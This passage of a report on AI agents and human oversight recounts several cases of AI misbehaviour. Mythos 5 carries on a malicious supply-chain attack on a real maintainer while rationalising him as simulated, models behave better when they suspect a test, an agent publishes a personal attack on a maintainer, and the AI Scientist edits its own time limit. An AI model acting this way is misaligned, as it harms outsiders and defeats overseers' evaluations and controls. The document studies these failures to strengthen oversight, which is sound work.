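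To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation at AISI without internet access. When a long task fills a model's memory, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue the task or asked it questions about the maintainer.

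When the researchers asked, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly once the summary contained about four of the additions, saying that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. When they let it carry on, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 trials.

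If the model had been honestly mistaken about who was real, the mistake would have disappeared as the evidence built up. Its answers did change in that way, but its behaviour didn't. An evaluator who had interviewed the model about its plans would therefore have had good reason to pass it, even though passing it would have been a mistake.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion someone wants shapes how they read the evidence. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It gave more of these bad arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same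 company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the bad arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the task continue.

Anthropic replayed the original run many times and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed, this fell to 13%. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers (figures from Bot Mutiny). Anthropic's researchers, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026), call this "a kind of 'momentum'", in which the model infers from its notes and past actions that someone has already approved its course.

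The two sets of results are more compatible than they might seem. AISI stepped in just before the malicious submission, when the plan was well advanced, and evidence made no difference. Anthropic's successful change came earlier and altered the model's reasoning instead of adding facts for it to interpret. Momentum could explain why a late warning fails, and motivated reasoning could explain how the model deals with it.

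Both explanations rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which may not reflect what drives their behavior. AISI also lacks details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so its suggestion that training rewarded finishing tasks at the expense of sound reasoning remains a hypothesis. Whatever the cause, when a model wrongly concludes that nobody is being deceived, the deception is hard to catch because the model's reasoning will look innocent to anyone who reads it.

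### Do newer models behave better?

Newer Anthropic models did much less of this. In the company's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security exercises that each offered a chance to attack outsiders. The stages of an attack included creating a false identity and trying to influence a human reviewer, and the last was an attempt to deliver malicious code.

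| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
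| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same attitude could well go further, and the rate among OpenAI's models rose with each release, from 0% to 7% to 32%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities, among other things.

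Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while AISI says the models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same suspicion in Opus 5.5's reasoning in the rebuilt incident, and models that suspected a test generally didn't attack.

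Both explanations could be true at once. A model with better values and a model that has spotted the test would each decline and say that the attack was out of scope, so their stated reasons can't be used to tell them apart. Anthropic acknowledges a further weakness in its replays. The newer models were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had written, and a model may be less committed to another model's plan than to its own. If momentum is the problem, that alone could lower the rate.

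Suspicion can also distort the results in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks the whole environment is fake may attack in the belief that nobody will get hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra said that its tools were returning invented results, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. AISI replies that the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. It adds that Mythos 5 had also called its victim simulated when the victim was real, so a model's statement that nothing is real is a poor excuse.

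On this evidence, Anthropic's newer models clearly behave better in tests, but we don't know how much better they would behave elsewhere. The two organisations exchanged transcripts and findings, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is due to review the incident independently.

If a model passes an evaluation because it recognised the test, its grade may be better than it earned. The effect is the same as if the evaluator had graded it leniently, although the model hasn't charmed or even spoken to her.

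### What the known cases lack

Another agent had put pressure on a maintainer before Mythos 5 did. Anthropic recounts on its Alignment Science Blog that an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected the code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to try to make him change his mind, but he didn't.

There is no complete public example of a model building goodwill with its own overseer and then using that goodwill to get something it is after.

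| Case | Goodwill came first | Model sought the favour | Person asked oversaw the model | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the worker | No | Yes, for a task that testers set | No | Yes |
| Lemoine and LaMDA | Yes | Unclear | Yes | By him, not by Google |
| Return of GPT-4o | Yes, with users | No sign of it | Yes, the company | Yes, for six months |
| Mythos 5 and the maintainer | No | Yes | No | No |
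| MJ Rathbun and the maintainer | No | Yes | No | No |

Nobody has shown that a model people had grown attached to was trying to get anything from them. The models that clearly were trying to get something approached strangers and lied to them or bullied them. Current models may not use rapport to win concessions, or they may seldom have had both a reason to and enough time. Mythos 5, for example, had 34 hours, and the maintainer it approached was suspicious early on.

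The lack of recorded cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because such cases can easily go unnoticed. AISI found its incident through odd network traffic, Lemoine went to a newspaper, and GPT-4o's users protested in public. But an operator who let a friendly agent skip a review would trigger no alert and would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

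## Do training and warnings make people harder to win over?

An employer could try to protect the people who oversee its AI agents by teaching them how rapport and false stories win concessions. Researchers have tested such training mostly against human strangers who wanted keys, passwords or personal details, and more recently have tested warnings about persuasive AI.

### Leaflets against strangers

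In the experiment where university staff gave a stranger their office keys, 31 people working for the researchers visited 118 employees and asked for their keys. Half of the employees, chosen at random, had already received information about the dangers of such tricks, how to recognise one and what to do about it. Of those who hadn't received the information, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37% of those who had. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a later summary by Jan-Willem Bullée, who led the research, gives the higher figure as 59%.

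The information very probably caused the drop, but with groups of about 60 people, the true difference could be from about 8 to 43 percentage points. Half of the visitors also appealed to authority, which had no significant effect.

The protection from a warning may not last long. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had callers tell 48 researchers at a Dutch university that their computers were sending out spam and ask them to install a program. Before the calls, 22 of the researchers had received a leaflet about telephone scams and a card holder with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." Of the 26 who hadn't, 12 installed the program. Among those who had, one of the 11 called a week later installed it, compared with six of the 11 called after two weeks.

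These groups are too small to show how fast the effect fades. On an exact test, a gap as large as the one between one week and two would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Bullée and colleagues also counted anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet as not having received it. This put people who had ignored it in the comparison group, which may have made the leaflet look more effective.

Everyone in the two-week group still remembered the leaflet. Bullée and colleagues suggest that the advice may have been too abstract to come to mind during the call, or that people thought scams happened to others. Knowledge can last longer, though. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, cite earlier work in which people still did better four months after training than before it, but not after six months.

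Other Dutch research found no protection. Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, asked visitors to a shopping district for their email address, nine digits of their bank account number and details of their online purchases. Some visitors first answered questions meant to make them think about online deception, and some were warned not to disclose personal information. Overall, 79.1% gave their email address and 43.5% gave the bank digits. Neither the questions nor the warning reduced disclosure, and there were signs that the warning backfired.

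Junger and Montoya also worked on the telephone experiment, so a difference between research teams is unlikely to explain the conflict. The lessons differed more. University staff learned how a scam works and what to do about one, while the shoppers seem to have had only a reminder of the danger. The requests differed too. A stranger asking for an office key is odd, and an employee can refuse by saying it belongs to the university. A questionnaire in a shopping street is ordinary, and the shoppers were free to share their own details. The warning may even have reassured some shoppers, since someone who cautions people about fraud seems unlikely to commit it. That is speculation, but an AI agent that often gives security advice could gain trust in the same way.

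Bullée and Junger's *Social engineering* (2020) pooled 37 results from 19 studies with 23,146 participants. Training and information helped overall, and the effective programmes were relatively intensive and had a specific focus. Playing a game, for instance, tended to work better than reading a text. But about one in three programmes had no effect or made people more vulnerable.

### Phishing training

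Phishing emails are disguised as messages from a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. Many employers send fake ones to their own staff and show a training page to anyone who clicks. They can do this with thousands of people at once, so there is far more evidence about this training than about leaflets.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed eight months of phishing exercises involving 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, an American health system. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month. The health system had randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, which saw only an error message after clicking. On average, the click rate in the training groups was just 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group.

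The content of the email mattered far more than the training. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Staff also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier.

Ho and colleagues think the training pages failed largely because few people learned anything from them. Only employees who clicked saw a page, so about nine in ten got no training in a typical month. Yet 56% of staff clicked at least once over the eight months, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. More than half of the visits to the pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of visits.

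Some of the pages were interactive exercises, and people who finished one were about 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who started one without finishing. This may be because the people who finished were more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a page of plain advice did no better than those who closed it. But finishing an exercise may have taken more diligence than finishing a page of advice, since the exercises required an answer to every question and fewer people finished them.

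Compulsory training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. All but 462 completed a course before they received a fake email, and about half of those trained also did interactive exercises. Neither version had a significant effect on how many people clicked or reported the email. But the untrained group was so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit. With 462 people and a click rate of around 10%, chance alone could move the group's rate by almost three percentage points either way, more than the whole improvement in San Diego.

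Ho and colleagues also describe two experiments by Lain and others. The first followed 14,000 employees of a large organisation for 15 months, and those who received training clicked more often than those who didn't. In a later, smaller experiment, training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing again. Training may therefore help mostly by reminding people that phishing exists. That would fit the telephone experiment, in which people remembered the leaflet after two weeks but no longer acted on it.

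### From a single email to weeks of friendly work

Most of these lessons teach people to notice something wrong with a message, such as a misspelt address or a strange link. An agent's message contains no such clue, because it really does come from the agent. People can safely delete a suspicious email, but an operator needs her agent's messages to do her job, so she would have to pick out one bad request from hundreds of good ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which examines alerts that appear during a chat, points out that manipulative replies are mixed in with helpful ones and that people often mistake the manipulative ones for ordinary help.

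Phishing works better when the sender is familiar with the reader's work. In Rozema and Davis's study, 7% of people clicked on the phishing emails that were easiest to spot and 15% on the hardest, which had few errors and closely matched the company's normal business. An agent that had spent six weeks on a project could fit its requests to the operator's work much better than a stranger could.

Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson argue that telephone scams can be more effective than email scams, partly because people in a live conversation feel they must respond quickly. They warned 186 people at a university that a scam call would come within three months, and the calls still deceived a large fraction of them. An agent waiting for a reply in a chat window may create some of the same pressure, though the operator can leave it waiting.

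The phishing results may understate how much training would help operators. People often click a link with little thought, but an operator may stop to think before waiving a review. Operators who do are more likely to remember what they were taught, at least if they haven't already approved 50 other requests that day.

### Learning that one has been fooled

People may ignore training because they don't think they need it. CREST describes a survey of Dutch academics in which nobody expected to install software at a stranger's request over the phone, and only 3% expected to hand over their office key. In Bullée's experiments, 40% installed the software and 59% gave up the key.

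Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, looked for a way to overcome this overconfidence. In the first of three experiments, they taught people to distinguish advertisements that used an authority figure fairly from those that did so deceptively. Afterwards, people found the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the fair ones more persuasive. In a second experiment, the lesson also worked on advertisements that people hadn't seen before, and its effect lasted and carried over outside the laboratory.

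In the third experiment, resistance was greatest when the researchers also showed participants that they were personally vulnerable to deceptive advertisements. Hearing that people in general are easy to fool isn't enough, presumably because people can assume they are the exception, which is harder to believe just after falling for a deceptive advertisement.

The phishing exercises used much the same idea. People who clicked immediately saw a training page telling them they had failed a test, but the pages hardly helped. Sagarin and colleagues may have had better results because volunteers in an experiment tend to read what they are given, while hospital staff could close the page and go back to their patients. It is also easier to find an advertisement unconvincing than to refuse a person who is waiting for an answer.

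An organisation could give an overseer a similar lesson by slipping a harmless but improper request into her agent's normal work. If she approved it, someone could show her what she had missed, which she would find harder to ignore than a web page. This exercise might not correct a bias that comes from taking sides, though. The auditors from Arthur Andersen had seen their firm collapse, and they still favoured the company they imagined had hired them.

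### Telling people what an AI is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. An overseer already knows this, and a label seems to do little to protect anyone else. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about public policy written by an AI model. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, although 94.6% of the people who saw one believed it.

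Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in live conversations and tested a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

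| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because at least 98% of people realised they were talking to an AI even without it. The instructions did tell people something new, and those who read them argued back more. They were still persuaded to some extent, despite knowing exactly what the chatbot was trying to do.

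Overseers can't always get this kind of disclosure. A company can show its operator the instructions it gave an agent, but if the agent learned in training to seek approval, that won't appear in the instructions. A general warning would be more useful, if it works. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a model that tried to change their political views, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively.

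Warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the model would argue for, but this made no significant difference. The estimates were imprecise, so warnings that name the side could be somewhat better or worse than general ones. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced the shift by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

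A warning may help less when persuasion looks like help. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people shopped, some with chatbots that promoted sponsored products. One group was warned about the promotion and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted item. The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't account for them when judging the chatbot's recommendations. An agent's request for an exception is more like such a recommendation than like a political argument, because the operator has come to the agent for help and doesn't expect to be persuaded.

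In the political experiments, people read the warning just before a short conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. In Claude Code, testers similarly became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more permission prompts. People could also start to ignore a warning shown at the start of every session with an agent. All of these results also concern opinions or purchases, and no participant had more than one conversation with the model.

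### Refusing honest requests

Suspicion has a downside when most requests are honest. People who read the chatbot's instructions rated it about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than those who saw only the label, and they found the conversation more manipulative. Their judgement was fair, because the chatbot had been told to hide its purpose, but an operator who felt the same about an honest agent might reject good work.

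Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether people who had read the warning would still accept sound advice from a model with no hidden aim. The key and telephone experiments have a similar gap. Every request in them was dishonest, so a leaflet that made staff refuse everybody would have looked like a complete success. Sagarin and colleagues tested both kinds of message, and their lesson made people more receptive to the fair ones.

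Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a year, of which ten are improper. If training has the same effect on the operator as the information had on the university staff, she will refuse two or three more of those ten. If it also makes her refuse an extra 5% of the proper requests, she will turn down about 50 more of them, or roughly 20 for every extra improper one she stops. This is worthwhile if an improper request could expose every customer's data and a refusal causes a ten-minute delay, but not if the improper requests are trivial and each refusal holds up urgent work.

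Phishing exercises have other drawbacks, including stress, lost staff time and false reports that the IT department has to investigate. Training for overseers would have some of the same drawbacks, particularly if it relied on surprise tests.

### How much can an organisation expect from training alone?

In the key experiment and the political experiments with chatbots, information or a warning beforehand reduced the influence on people by between two-fifths and half. In the telephone experiment, the reduction was about four-fifths one week after people received a leaflet, but that group had only 11 people and the benefit was gone a week later. Routine phishing training in San Diego made people about a tenth less likely to click. The effect on an overseer who has come to like and rely on her agent is unknown, but it is probably nearer the low end of these results, because she knows the agent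 and should approve most of its requests.

Even halving the rate at which an overseer grants improper requests leaves a lot of risk when requests keep coming. Suppose she grants one in ten and receives 20 a year. If her decisions are independent, she has an 88% chance of granting at least one. Halving her rate to one in 20 lowers that chance only to 64%. Clicks added up in a similar way among the San Diego employees. Only 9.7% clicked in the first month, but more than half had clicked at least once by the eighth.

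Training is still worth some effort, because a short reminder takes little time and one alert person can protect others. Rozema and Davis studied groups of employees who had received the same fake email. In 36% to 55% of cases, someone reported it before anyone clicked, though training did not significantly raise that share. An operator who works alone with an agent lacks this protection, because no colleague sees the same request. She also can't be relied on to report every attempt at elicitation, because people are poor judges of what they have disclosed.

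An organisation should therefore expect training to reduce improper concessions somewhat, and plan for trained people to still make some. The advice on Bullée's card holder to verify all requests is sensible, but an overseer can follow it only if she can check the agent's story without relying on the agent.

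## Which procedures protect a decision when the overseer has been won over?

If the operator in the billing example has come to like her agent, the company can try to make her more wary or reduce how much her liking affects the decision. When the agent asks on Friday to skip the review, the request could go to an engineer on another team, who phones the second engineer to ask whether she is really away. The operator then no longer decides whether the change goes live, though she may like the agent as much as before.

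Procedures that protect a decision when the overseer has been won over either move it to someone outside the relationship or give the decision-maker information that didn't come through that relationship. Regulators, banks and public offices have long used both, mostly against bribery and conflicts of interest. Some studies of these procedures track real decisions for years, which research on training rarely does. However, little of the evidence isolates the effect of rapport.

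### Independent auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly emissions audit, and each used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. This was usually less than the required measurements cost to take, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

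The trial covered 473 factories and put about half of them under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

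Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a drop of about 80%. For particulates, *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of factories were breaking the law, while ordinary audits reported violations at only 7%.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

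Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The researchers tested the measures as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors started being paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. A factory can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecks the readings, and rechecks do less good if auditors need a reputation for leniency to get hired.

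The old rules stopped a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and dishonest auditors could lose their licence. Those safeguards weren't enough while factories could choose their next auditor. An AI developer that changes its outside evaluators every year but picks each new one itself could have the same problem.

The trial is less informative about overseers who are biased without knowing it. Many of the auditors must have known that their readings were false, and they had a financial reason to supply them. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, advisers who valued a company stayed biased even when they were paid to be accurate. An auditor can measure a chimney's emissions, but no instrument can determine whether a model's odd answer was an attempt to deceive. The case for independence is therefore strongest where someone else can repeat the measurement.

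### Rotation

An organisation can also limit how long an overseer oversees the same party. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose policy was to give each business borrower a new loan officer after three years. The officers recommended how much to lend and rated each borrower's risk every month from 1 to 5. The study compared these ratings with those other banks gave the same firms.

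Over the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic and worse at predicting default. After accounting for the other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms with the safer rating of 1 by the end of the second year, but they were 28 percentage points more likely to by the end of the third, when a handover was close.

Ratings improved in the third year even when the officer ended up keeping the borrower, so the prospect of a successor was apparently enough to make officers more honest.

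Officers had a career reason to hide bad news, since a borrower's troubles reflected badly on them. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. But the damage to an officer's career was two to four times as great when a successor exposed the problem. An operator who has vouched for her agent for six weeks may also want to play down its faults, whether or not she likes the agent. The study therefore supports rotation but doesn't show that it counteracts rapport.

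*Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested rotation in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. Students played 30 rounds of a game in which one player could send money to another, who then chose between two options. One option helped the sender but cost everyone else in the room money. The instructions did not mention bribery.

Players chose the harmful option in 43.3% of rounds when they kept the same partner, and in 14.3% when they got a random partner every round. The average bribe offered was also 44% lower with random partners. The players with fixed partners came from an earlier experiment, so players weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Abbink acknowledges that changing partners every round is far more drastic than anything an office could do.

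In later experiments, too, rotation made officials less likely to return a favour. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that just as many firms offered bribes with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer of them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries who had taken a bribe were less likely to do what the briber wanted if the briber was a stranger.

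In these games, rotation works partly because a corrupt official can't expect more money from the same person later. An AI agent has no money to offer, but an operator may expect it to keep being helpful, and rotation would remove that expectation too. However, the players didn't have time to grow fond of each other, so the games don't test whether rotation protects against fondness.

Rotation also has drawbacks. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied crop loans from a state-owned Indian bank that moved its loan officers after about three years. The loans all fell due after 12 months, so an officer near the end of a term knew that a successor would have to collect them. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

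Bhowal and colleagues think the officers took less care because the bank couldn't tell whom to blame. The farmers had no accounts or tax records, so a successor couldn't check why an officer had thought a borrower reliable. But the officers lent less often to people who had defaulted before as their terms neared an end, because those defaults were on record and a successor could check them.

Rotating the people who oversee an agent should work better if each decision leaves a record that the next person can check. The agent's logs would provide much of this record, but if the agent works on a billing system, for example, they wouldn't contain everything its operator has learned about which parts break easily. An operator in her last week might also approve a change that she would have refused if she had to deal with the consequences.

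### Two approvers are better than one only if they differ

Suppose each reviewer gives way to an improper request with probability 0.2, and a request needs the approval of two reviewers. If they decide independently, both give way 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But reviewers often make the same mistakes. If p is the probability that each gives way and r is the correlation between their decisions, then

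chance that both give way = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a request needs approval from two reviewers, each of whom would approve 20% of improper requests. If their errors are independent, 4% of improper requests get past both, so the second reviewer stops four-fifths of those that a single reviewer would have let through. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share that gets past both rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, and the second reviewer stops only two-fifths.

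Adding a second reviewer also blocks more proper requests. The last column of the table shows this effect if each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, with the same correlation.

| Reviewers | Improper requests approved | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 5% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 10% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 7% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 20% | 5% |

Two reviewers' decisions will be correlated if both rely on the agent's summary, face the same deadline or have spent months with the same model. The second reviewer may also be influenced by knowing that the first approved. A company could reduce the correlation by choosing the second reviewer from another team, giving that person the original files and recording each decision before either reviewer sees the other's.

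People may also check less carefully if they know that somebody else will check too. If each reviewer then gives way with probability 0.35 and the correlation is still 0.5, both give way about 24% of the time, which is more often than a single reviewer who feels responsible would.

The evidence for requiring a second approval is mixed. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, wrote that the rule "lacks both theoretical and empirical justification", although many people consider it one of the strongest measures against corruption. In Schikora's laboratory game, the rule increased corrupt behaviour. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference in a game played once but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

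Most of the nurses who could consult colleagues refused an improper order, but they also knew the drug, which may partly explain why. In laboratory bribery experiments, two people can agree to share the proceeds, whereas two reviewers of an agent's request usually gain nothing by being fooled. Requiring a second approval may therefore work better against charm than against bribery, though these experiments don't test that.

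### Facts that don't come from the agent

Checking through a separate channel means getting a fact from a source that the agent doesn't control. An operator can run the tests herself instead of reading the agent's account of them, or phone the second engineer instead of trusting a message that the engineer is away. The team's calendar doesn't count as a separate channel if the agent can edit it.

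The repeat measurements in Gujarat are good evidence for this kind of check, but only as part of the package. There is tentative evidence that they also had an effect by themselves. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers began rechecking readings at some factories still audited under the old rules. Audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked then reported more accurately at such factories.

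In the Mythos 5 incident, a developer checked this way by running the model's code instead of relying on its emails. But a separate check mainly tests whether a story is true. If the second engineer really is away, the phone call will confirm it, and somebody still has to decide whether her absence justifies skipping the review.

Written criteria can help with that decision by settling in advance what counts as a good enough reason, though the evidence for them here is indirect. The bank in Argentina also had a computer rate each borrower, using a fixed formula and figures that others could verify. An officer's fondness for a borrower or career worries could not influence the formula. Its ratings showed no systematic pattern as a handover approached, while the officers' own ratings changed markedly.

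But people can still influence what goes into a formula. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied loans decided solely by such a formula, where officers earned more by lending more. The officers increasingly tried an application several times until it passed the cut-off, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. An operator who wanted to help her agent could similarly reword a request until it met the criteria. A record of every attempt would reveal this.

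In blind grading, the grader doesn't know whose work they are grading. Medical researchers do this when they don't tell the people measuring patients' recovery who received the drug. In an AI evaluation, the grader would not know which model produced the answers and would never have talked to it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides indirect evidence that it helps to ignore what an agent says about itself. It describes a model that decides whether a coding agent may take an action. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

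When Anthropic let the reviewer see the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overreached. But the set had only 52 cases, and the reviewer may have done worse simply because it had more to read. When the reviewer couldn't see the user's messages either, it let through fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A human grader who knows too little about a task could make the same mistake.

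### How a check fails when nobody persuades anyone

All these procedures depend on somebody paying attention. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

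Approving a plan is one decision about something the user cares about, while permission requests interrupt the work, perhaps fifty times a day. People may therefore examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. The gap doesn't prove this, because someone may reject a plan to get a different feature rather than because they spotted a danger.

Many users limit the permission requests they receive. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

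The share of sessions in which the agent runs without step-by-step approval roughly doubles as users gain experience. Anthropic notes that some of these users may just be changing a default setting that never suited them. Better performance also seems to justify some of the extra freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

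Oversight can fail even when an AI uses no charm or deception. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that a human check works only if the person knows the system's limits, can see what it is doing, can control it and has time to step in. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice.

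One example is the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit during testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Even someone who disliked the system could easily have missed this if they looked only at the finished result.

Passi and Singh support their argument with examples but don't measure how often such failures happen. Still, their conditions apply to every procedure in this section. A second approver who gets the agent's summary and ten seconds to read it lacks most of those conditions, and will probably share the blame if something goes wrong.

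If an agent makes 100 requests a day and a proper independent check takes ten minutes, checking every request would take almost 17 hours. Reviewers can't have enough time for that, so an organisation has to choose which requests to check fully. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic judged that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, checking only irreversible actions would mean about one ten-minute check a day. However, the estimate came from a model that didn't always have information about what happened next, and a reversible action such as reading a secret file can still do harm.

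### Grading an evaluation

An evaluator has to interact with a model to test it, but someone else can grade the results. The developer and the graders could agree on written criteria before the tests begin. The graders would then score the transcripts without knowing which model they came from, and a second group would regrade a random fifth of them. To follow the Gujarat trial more fully, an outside body would assign the graders and pay them from a common fund, so that the developer couldn't choose lenient ones.

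If there are 200 transcripts and each takes 15 minutes, the grading takes 50 hours and the regrading another ten. The graders would also lack some of the evaluator's expertise. She may have noticed that the model's manner changed when she mentioned the test, which someone reading a single transcript could miss. She could send the graders notes, but then they would also learn her opinion of the model. One compromise would be to let her use the notes to raise concerns but not to excuse failures.

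Blind grading can also fail if graders recognise a model by its style, which is more likely when they use it every day. And blind grading doesn't help if the model behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

### Widening an agent's permissions

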